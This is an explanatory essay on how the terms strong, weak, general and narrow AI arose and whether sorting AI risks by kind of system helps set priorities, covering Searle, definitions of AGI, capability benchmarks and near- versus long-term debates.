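# Strong and Weak AI as a Basis for Setting Priorities in AI Risk Work

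## What "strong", "weak", "general" and "narrow" AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things that require intelligence in people. These systems already cause harm when face recognition software leads police to arrest the wrong person, hiring programs mark down good applicants, or fraudsters clone voices. They may cause other harms later, and some researchers expect future systems that nobody will be able to control. Money, trained researchers and political attention are scarce, so funders, governments and campaigners have to decide which of these risks to prioritize.

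Many people who set priorities in AI risk work do so by the kind of system involved. They distinguish narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task or a few very similar tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, roughly, a system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, Glenn complains that governments and bodies such as the European Union and the OECD have written principles and strategies for narrow AI but given little attention to AGI. Critics of the interest in AGI complain that narrow systems are hurting people now and get too little attention. Both Glenn and these critics assume that it makes sense to sort the risks by kind of system.

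One reason for the habit is that the range of things a system can do looks like a rough ceiling on the harm it can do. A program that reads X-rays can misread X-rays, while a system that can do nearly any mental work could go wrong in nearly any line of work. Another reason is that narrow systems tend to have an obvious overseer. A medical regulator can judge the X-ray program, but it is much less clear who should judge a system that could do the work of every profession.

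The sorting also loosely matches a division among the people who do the work. The AI safety community is best known for research on advanced AI and extreme risks. These include existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The AI ethics community is best known for work on bias, accountability and other present harms, meaning damage that AI systems are already doing to people. The two groups overlap. Many safety researchers test models that are already on the market, and ethics researchers write about both large language models and narrow classifiers. Commentators often call the safety community's concerns "long-term" and the ethics community's "near-term", but this is a division by date and need not match a division by kind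 of system.

Many writers use "strong" and "weak" AI interchangeably with "general" and "narrow" AI, which causes confusion because the two pairs began as different distinctions. "Strong" and "weak" originally concerned whether a machine could have a mind, while "general" and "narrow" concerned the range of tasks it could do.

### Searle's two theses

The philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" and "weak AI" as names for two views about computers and minds, not for types of machine. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) defines weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers formulate and test hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the programmed computer literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and its program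 thereby explains how humans understand. Searle had no objection to weak AI and argued only against strong AI.

The working example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although no sentence in the story states this. Schank's program could make the same kind of inference because it stored a representation of what people know about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program literally understood the story.

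Searle answered with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. An English speaker who knows no Chinese is shut in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The person uses the rules to identify Chinese symbols purely by their shapes and to choose which symbols to hand back when others come in. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the returned symbols answers, but the person inside doesn't know this. With practice, the person's answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet the person still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since the person is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

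Defenders of strong AI replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and scratch paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise everything and work outdoors, and would then contain the entire system but still understand no Chinese. Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that a person manipulating symbols inside the robot would not even know that some of them came from a camera. Paul and Patricia Churchland challenged the intuition behind the thought experiment. They argued that in a brain-like machine, where very many agents each do a small part of the processing, nobody should expect any single agent to understand the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* covers these exchanges and several more, and judges the debate inconclusive.

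Searle accepted that machines can think. He held that brains are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that a program alone could produce thinking. He also set no limit on what a computer can do. In his thought experiment, the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he concludes that there would still be no understanding.

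Later textbooks changed the definitions a little. In the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* of an older edition of their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define the "weak AI hypothesis" as the assertion that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the "strong AI hypothesis" as the assertion that machines that do so are actually thinking. Weak AI, which for Searle was about a tool for psychology, became a claim about intelligent behaviour, while strong AI remained a thesis about minds. They add that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and do not care about the strong one, as long as their programs work.

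### Where "general" and "narrow" come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, worried that self-replicating factories built by nanotechnology would set off an unstable arms race, and that advanced AI could produce the same dilemmas even if the nanotechnology never worked. The paper defines this AI by three conditions: it rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, it can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and people can use it in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations where they would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud added that such systems "do not have to be 'conscious'" and need no ability irrelevant to their use.

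The reasoning behind that remark bears on risk. Gubrud observed that people, more than materials or technology, limit the scale of arms production and war. They get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and sometimes resist orders. A machine that could replace human brains in running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle would remove those limits, and the resulting war machine would act "without delay or resistance". This argument holds whether or not the machine has experiences. The first definition of AGI was therefore based on capability and written for an argument about danger.

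Gubrud's phrase did not spread. It reappeared independently around 2002, when Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel were editing a book on ambitious AI projects and needed a title. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel recalled in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that this seemed too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had earlier worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that name, and Goertzel heard of Gubrud's earlier use only some years after adopting the term.

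The editors rejected the existing term "strong AI", and Goertzel gives two reasons in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. First, the opposite of strong is weak, and it seemed insulting to call existing programs weak when IBM's Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Second, "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel is right about this, but he describes the meaning loosely, as the view that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it has one. Searle defines strong AI by the program a system runs rather than by its behaviour.

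The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was less careful to keep the two pairs of terms separate, and contrasted "narrow" AI with "strong" AI. In a 2005 magazine essay, which *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes at length, he defined "narrow" AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples included programs that route phone calls, diagnose heart disease, land aircraft, invest money and guide autonomous weapons, and he thought that civilisation would stop functioning if they all shut down. He defined "strong" AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence.

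Pennachin and Goertzel use "narrow AI" with much the same meaning in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their book. They apply it to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem-proving. They grant that some of these programs are extremely successful, so "narrow" doesn't imply poor quality. It is also hard to read the word as "harmless", since Kurzweil's list includes weapons and a trillion dollars of automated investments.

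In a later collection, Wang and Goertzel describe AGI research more exactly, as work that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, not tied to any narrow set of problems and able to generalise broadly to fundamentally new areas. A program with a long list of skills may lack this ability, because it could do five hundred tasks using a separate module that engineers had built for each, and still fail at the next one. Pei Wang's overview of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, traces the inspiration for AGI to psychology's notion of general intelligence, or the "g factor", which IQ tests are supposed to measure. None of these definitions depends on whether the system has a mind.

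### How the two pairs became one

Teaching material sometimes merges weak AI with narrow AI. The Open University's *Strong artificial intelligence*, a page from a computing course, quotes Searle's definition of strong AI accurately. It then describes weak AI as a practical programme for building systems that behave intelligently without necessarily copying human mental processes, and adds that such systems are "likely to be quite narrow in their behavioural scope". Elsewhere, the course gives the example of a program that is good at chess but useless at checkers, language or medical diagnosis. Searle said nothing about how many tasks a program can do, so his definition does not support the step from "does not copy the mind" to "does only one thing". That step was a fair guess about the software of its day, but large language models are a counterexample. Their makers did not set out to reproduce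 human mental processes, yet the models translate, write code and answer medical questions.

Company explainers now treat "strong" and "weak" AI as synonyms for "general" and "narrow" AI. IBM's *What is strong AI?* describes "Weak AI, also known as narrow AI" as AI that performs a specific task, and contrasts it with strong AI, which can perform a variety of functions. IBM also explains there that for Searle, strong AI would require an actual mind with consciousness or understanding. This gives readers the impression that versatility and consciousness arrive together. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a security article from Marine Corps University, goes further and uses "strong AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably for an artificial intellect far beyond human ability.

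In Searle's phrase, "strong" describes the hypothesis, which claims more than the weak one. Tim Tyler, a commentator on machine intelligence, suggests in *Against Strong AI* that people overheard experts arguing about the strong AI hypothesis and thought "strong" meant that the machines were powerful. He offers no documents in support, so this is a conjecture, though a believable one, and Kurzweil's usage probably added to the confusion. Tyler recommends dropping the term "strong AI". A milder remedy is to keep it for Searle's thesis and use "AGI" for systems that can do nearly everything. Some teachers already separate the two ideas. Students of Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* are expected to distinguish narrow from general AI and to explain why that distinction differs from the philosophical one between weak and strong AI.

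### Generality without a mind, and a mind without generality

Suppose a system can run a mine, fly an aircraft, analyse intelligence reports, plan a battle and do almost any other mental work, but has no experiences and understands nothing in Searle's sense. It would fully meet Gubrud's definition of AGI. If the Chinese Room argument is sound, any AGI that owed its abilities to its program alone would be like this. Someone can therefore reject strong AI completely and still expect AGI within a few years.

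A machine that could only sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones might conceivably be conscious of the colour red. Nobody has reason to think that such a machine exists, but Searle's argument allows for one if its hardware had the right causal powers. If its program alone were enough to make it conscious, strong AI would be true, even though the machine would be about as narrow as a machine can be. The early debate included less extreme examples. Strong AI's supporters credited Schank's program, which answered questions about simple stories, with understanding. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, even wrote that "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs", and a thermostat does only one thing. Searle thought the remark absurd, not because thermostats do so little, but because if they had beliefs, minds would be everywhere and strong AI could not explain what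 is special about minds.

Most questions of risk depend only on the range and quality of a system's behaviour. If letters from the Chinese Room persuaded pensioners to hand over their savings, the pensioners would lose just as much whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese. Russell and Norvig similarly note that English speakers say aeroplanes fly but do not say submarines swim, and that the difference has no effect on naval engineers or submarine users.

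Searle objected that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us all wet. *Philosophical Foundations* answers that a simulation of addition is addition and a simulation of a chess game is a chess game, so the question is whether mental processes are more like storms or more like addition and chess. That question remains open for understanding. It is easier to settle for abilities that could make AI dangerous, such as planning an attack or finding a flaw in a bank's software. These are like chess, because the output of a simulated planner is a plan that people or machines can carry out.

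A sceptic may answer that a system without real understanding will break down when conditions change, and so will never be very dangerous. This is a prediction about performance that may well be true of a given system, and testers can check it by setting the system unfamiliar tasks. If the system copes with them, any lack of understanding has not protected anyone. Similarly, when discussions of loss of control refer to an AI system's "goals", the term can describe how the system behaves. A chess program steers towards checkmate despite its opponent's resistance, whether or not it wants to win.

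Searle's question does matter for the moral status of AI, meaning whether an AI system could itself be wronged or made to suffer.

### AGI, general-purpose AI and superintelligence

Even if we ignore the question of whether machines have minds, "AGI" has no agreed definition. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, then lists several alternatives. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which excludes a system that answers every question brilliantly but cannot complete a job on its own. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which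 outperforms all skilled humans. Other definitions use economic results, such as 100 billion dollars in profits or 10 per cent growth in world output. METR itself defines AGI as AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last months.

These definitions classify the same products differently. ChatGPT and Gemini as they stood in 2025 counted as "Emerging AGI" on the Google DeepMind scale but fell well short of AGI by METR's own standard. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agree about what every model can do.

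General-purpose AI covers existing models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, whether or not they count as AGI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses the term this way in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, which describes the capabilities of general-purpose AI systems as having risen steadily for a decade and treats human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive skills as still to come. The term is useful because many of the systems people now argue about are not built for one task but are not AGI by the stricter definitions.

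An AI system's generality, the range of different tasks it can do, is separate from how well it does each of them. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaFold, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, exceeds all human scientists at predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Both systems are narrow, and both are superhuman at their one task. They do not fit the usual scale, which treats intelligence as one quantity and places narrow AI below the human level, AGI at about that level, and superintelligence above both, exceeding human intelligence in practically all domains. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) criticises this scale. Goertzel has proposed a formal measure of generality that keeps it separate from degree of intelligence, and adds that no real system will ever be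 totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

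## Where the line between narrow and general systems falls

If no real system will ever be totally general, anyone who sorts AI risks by kind of system has to decide how broad a system must be to count as general. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the scientific evidence, needed a dividing line because it covers general-purpose AI but not narrow AI. Bengio chaired the report, 96 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel.

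### A working definition and what it leaves out

The definition distinguishes models from systems. A model, such as GPT-4, is the trained mathematical core of an AI product, and a system, such as the ChatGPT app, is the product that developers build around one or more models. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do them. Any system that runs on a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose.

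A general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose after developers adapt it to a narrower set of tasks, whether they train it further on a smaller dataset, write instructions for it, or connect it to other software. By this rule, a chatbot that only answers questions about train times is general-purpose AI if it runs on a large language model.

A system can also count as general-purpose when its tasks all fall within a single field. The report lists AlphaFold-3, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as an example of advanced general-purpose AI. AlphaFold-3 predicts the structure of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It qualifies because the definition includes AI that can do "a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks" within a domain such as structural biology, though the definition leaves open how distinct the tasks must be.

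The report lists biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations as harms that narrow AI can lead to, but leaves them outside its scope, along with lethal autonomous weapons. The experts wrote that narrow AI "can pose significant risks", but they excluded it because general-purpose AI had advanced fastest, researchers had studied the risks of general-purpose AI less, and other forums already dealt with subjects such as autonomous weapons. These are sensible reasons for dividing up work in 2025, but they are not claims that narrow and general AI are naturally distinct kinds of machine. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope again, and the EU AI Act has its own legal definition of general-purpose AI.

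The exclusion has an odd result for hiring, where the same harm can be in or out of scope depending on the system that causes it. If an employer trains a screening program from scratch on old CVs and it marks women down, the harm is out of scope because the program is narrow AI. If the employer instead has a large language model rank the CVs and gets the same result, the harm is in scope, and the report's section on bias in general-purpose AI would apply. The rejected applicant has the same complaint in both cases, but the remedy may differ, because the employer can retrain its own program, while a fault in the language model may affect thousands of other firms.

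In May 2026, more than 100 people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They adopted the same definition and concluded that narrow systems such as self-driving cars were out of scope. But they counted models that produce robotic actions as general-purpose. If a car maker replaced its purpose-built driving software with an adapted version of such a model, the car would be in scope even if it drove exactly as before.

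### Grading breadth and performance separately

A definition based on what a system runs on gives a yes or no answer. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, instead tried to measure what systems can do. Their "Levels of AGI" scheme, the source of Google DeepMind's five levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", is a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other.

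A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system at least as well as the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" system at least as well as the 99th. The comparison is only with people who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality has only two values. A narrow system does a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it may be far better at some of them.

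In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated it "Emerging AGI". Their grid also lists leading language models in the narrow column, as Competent at "a subset of tasks". The same model therefore counts as narrow or general depending on how many of its tasks the assessor considers.

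The scheme does not specify which tasks count, or how many a system must master to be general. Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They did not propose a test. It is easier to show that a system falls short of a level, because an assessor only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

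It is also odd to grade performance so finely and breadth so coarsely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a five-level scale for breadth as well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the two schemes, explains that these levels depend on the number and diversity of tasks that an agent masters. All four borders between the levels are open to dispute, but less depends on any one of them than on a single line between narrow and general.

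Morris and colleagues also grade autonomy on its own scale, from tools that a person fully controls to agents that act alone. This is useful because people often confuse generality with autonomy. A company can sell a very general model as a tool that only responds when asked a question, and can give a narrow trading program full control of an account.

### Scoring a model against an educated adult

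Another way to decide which tasks count is to take them from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and analysing which results rise and fall together. The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

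| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth its own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, working out a hidden rule from examples is worth four points, and understanding what other people know is worth two. A sample question on understanding what others know describes a shopper carrying a can of crisps to the till and asks whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. A sample request for memory storage is to repeat an address the user mentioned earlier that day.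 Anyone can give the tests and mark the answers by hand, so two examiners may reach different totals.

The total also depends on how the examiner combines the domains. Hendrycks and colleagues take a plain average, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises because great strength in one domain can hide a complete absence of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be called generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. GPT-5's plain average is 57 per cent, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of its ten domain scores, is zero because it scored zero in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system with a score of 90 per cent and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for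 each domain along with the total.

These scores are now old, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other tests show more recent progress. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by on-the-spot reasoning. At the test's release in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, while human testers solved every environment at the first attempt, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. The scoring exaggerated the gap, since an agent that took ten times as many steps as a person got only 1 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize's November results were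 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2.

It is harder to tell whether the score for memory storage is still zero, because that depends on what the examiner tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software that let it carry forward notes it selected. It scored 99.9 per cent, at a lower effort setting, with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Much of the measured ability therefore depended on how the surrounding software handled memory.

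Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such aids. They call it a "contortion" when developers use a very large working memory to make up for missing long-term storage, and they think it creates an illusion of generality. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead recommend assessing the whole system with its built-in tools, since developers often do not disclose how the parts work and a bare model behaves differently from the product. They admit this is a little like concluding that a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. For work on risk, testing the whole system is the better choice, because an agent that can keep track of a fraud for three weeks is just as dangerous to its victims if it stores its plans in a file.

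### Uneven capability

In the table, GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, an example of what researchers call jagged capability. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe leading models as expert at many challenging tasks but prone to fail at others that most people find simple. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

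Jaggedness can appear even among tests that look alike. In the November results from ARC Prize, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on the first ARC test, 81.7 per cent on the second and 2.55 per cent on the third. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. Gans argues that these failures are local and hard to see, so a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to rely on.

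People are uneven too, but they often know their weak spots and work around them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. It attributes some of the surprising failures of AI models to a lack of this ability to monitor and correct oneself. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* offers a more mechanical explanation, based on a small network trained on an artificial two-step task in which the second step used a result of the first. In learning the second step, the network acquired only a patchy version of the first, and the gaps explained part of its later failures. Nobody can yet check this as cleanly in a large commercial model, because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires.

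A single threshold for generality has to account for this unevenness, and each way of doing so has a drawback. If a system must reach the human standard on every task, one strange weakness disqualifies a system that can do almost any job. If only the average has to be high enough, a system with no lasting memory can pass. If the system must meet the standard on "most" tasks, as in Levels of AGI, the result can depend on which tasks someone chooses to list.

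Definitions also differ in which people they compare systems with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues use adults skilled at the task, while Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult who has mastered every domain on their list. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They would report the percentage of these people that a system outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, but they do not set a score at which AGI begins. Their approach can distinguish a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties from one that beats 99 per cent of people in nine and falls below the median in the tenth.

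OpenAI is developing AGI, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer expects to put a precise date on its arrival. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which he said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and the interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it arrives.

The more serious problem for setting priorities in risk work is that a system with uneven abilities can become dangerous before it becomes general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids or banks. A system could have either ability and still score zero on long-term memory. An overall AGI score is therefore a poor guide to when funders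 should start worrying about these abilities.

### Five systems sorted

The table compares three of the definitions by applying them to a conventional spam filter, a self-driving car with purpose-built software, AlphaFold-3, a hiring tool built on a language model, and a leading agent of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score any of these systems, so the last column gives estimates of how each would do on their tests.

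| System | *International AI Safety Report* | Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Narrow | Narrow, about Competent | Close to 0 |
| Self-driving car | Narrow | Narrow, Exceptional or Superhuman if it can drive anywhere | A few points |
| AlphaFold-3 | General-purpose | Narrow, Superhuman | Close to 0 |
| Hiring tool built on a language model | General-purpose | Narrow | A few points for the tool, 57 for the model if it is GPT-5 |
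| Leading agent of late 2026 | General-purpose | General, level open to dispute | No published score, probably well above 57 |

A spam filter is easy to classify as narrow. The closest example in the Levels of AGI grid is the toxicity detector, which flags abusive comments and counts as Competent Narrow AI. The classification is harder if an email company replaces the filter with a language model, because the new filter counts as general-purpose under the adaptation rule even though users see the same junk folder.

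All three definitions also place the car away from the general end, but for different reasons. Morris and colleagues treat driving as one clearly scoped task, and a car that needed no human driver anywhere would rate as Exceptional or Superhuman at it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that they dropped from the psychological list. The car might earn points for recognising objects and reacting quickly, but its ability to drive safely would hardly affect its score.

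The definitions classify AlphaFold-3 differently. The safety report treats its various predictions about molecules as distinct tasks, while Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold as narrow because it does one thing. They were rating an earlier version that only predicted the shapes of proteins, which explains part of the disagreement. They would probably still class AlphaFold-3 as narrow, because it cannot learn an unrelated skill, and their general category requires that ability. On the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would do about as badly as the spam filter. It has no general knowledge and cannot read a story, although it can do things in biology that no person can.

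Whether the hiring tool counts as narrow or general depends on which part of it the assessor looks at. The tool only ranks applicants, so it is narrow by function. The model inside could also write poems or debug software, which makes the tool general-purpose under the adaptation rule. Both descriptions are accurate. A regulator checking whether the tool treats applicants fairly needs the description of its function, while a researcher looking for the source of a bias may need the description of the model.

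The late-2026 agent is clearly not narrow. Its near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it can pick up tasks its makers never planned for. Whether it qualifies as "Competent AGI" is less certain, because that level requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues never specified which tasks count. Under the stricter standard of *A Definition of AGI*, a single missing ability would disqualify it as AGI.

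### A scale with a line drawn across it

The ability to learn new tasks is the best candidate for a difference in kind between narrow and general AI. A spam filter will never learn to play chess, however well it filters spam, while a general system can acquire skills that nobody gave it. But this ability also seems to come in degrees, so it may not divide AI into two categories. Models have scored 0.17, 2.55, 5.81, 30.2 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to measure how well they cope with the unfamiliar.

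Generality is therefore better understood as a scale, or as several scales that sometimes rank systems differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly describes Levels of AGI as a structured space for locating systems rather than a single threshold. The line in the safety report is a choice of scope that a group of experts made for stated reasons, and a group with a different job could reasonably draw it elsewhere.

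The line between narrow and general systems can still be worth keeping. Hospitals separate children's medicine from adult medicine, though they move patients across at different ages. The division helps to train specialists and does not imply that one group's illnesses matter more. General-purpose AI also needs its own specialists. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that one system may give medical advice, look for weaknesses in computer code and generate photographs, so its developers struggle to foresee how people will use it and to test it for every use. By contrast, the makers of a spam filter can list most of what might go wrong. The report adds that developers understand little about how their general-purpose models work, but this is a weaker reason for the line, because a neural network that only recognises faces can be just as opaque.

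Despite its odd results, the adaptation rule also has a practical advantage. It groups a product with the model whose faults it may inherit, so someone who finds a bias in one hiring tool knows to check other products built on the same model. People who understand recruitment and employment law still need to check the tool separately, whether it counts as narrow or general.

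## How generality relates to time, certainty and severity of harm

In arguments about priorities, people often use "general" and "narrow" to convey more than the range of tasks a system can do. When they describe a risk as one of general AI, they may mean that it lies in the future, that the evidence for it is speculative, or that it could be catastrophic. Describing a risk as one of narrow AI suggests documented harm that is happening now and affects a limited number of people. There are many exceptions to these associations, so a funder cannot reliably infer from the kind of system involved when the harm would come, how good the evidence is or how bad things could get. The exceptions have become more important since companies began selling general-purpose AI to the public.

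### Presentists, futurists and four dimensions

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the habit of linking narrow AI with the present to the field's early disappointments. Pioneers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to reach human-level thinking soon. When that didn't happen, most researchers turned to narrow programs for particular domains, and the mainstream came to distrust talk of the distant future. Baum calls people who want to focus on existing and near-term AI "presentists" and those who want to focus on radically transformative AI "futurists". In 2018 this division matched the one between narrow and general systems fairly well, because nearly all the AI in use was narrow.

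Baum attributes the disagreement between futurists and presentists more to their motives and values than to how the machines work. Some futurists want to build human-level machines. Others believe that all human lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive now, these futurists look for anything that could change humanity's long-term course. Presentists tend to be practical and prefer to work on systems they can examine. Baum finds it ironic that a belief in equality leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing software and others to set it aside because its effects on the distant future may be small.

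Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, describe two sets of issues, each with its own community of researchers: immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and longer-term, less certain concerns, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They think it is a mistake to treat the two as unconnected, because policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could affect what happens later, and people working on today's problems can use the other group's forecasts. But their description of the second set combines a time frame, a degree of certainty and a kind of system, so it is unclear where a concern with only two of these features belongs.

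Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, responded by taking the labels apart. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for clusters of properties, and sometimes defined the two terms by different properties. A 2017 guide to AI policy careers, for instance, defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. The first definition is about dates and the second is about technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four dimensions on which people's priorities differ:

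- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study effects that are fairly certain and well understood or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or to put very large ones first.

All four are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, but an existing system can have effects that last long after it is replaced. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need a lot of personal data will change people's expectations of privacy. An injustice that persists for fifty years is long-term by the standards of most social policy but brief by the standards of someone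 worried about extinction, so two people could agree about the effect and still disagree about whether it is a long-term risk.

Certainty and severity have more to do with people's motives. Someone who wants to prevent the largest harms may have to work on speculative ones, while someone who wants firm evidence may have to work on smaller ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a central cause of the split between the two communities. How to weigh a small chance of an enormous harm against a smaller but certain one is a question of expected value, and knowing what kind of system would cause the harm does not answer it.

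People who confuse the dimensions can argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered this claim about severity with evidence about time, citing survey data that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom never assumed in his argument that it would come soon.

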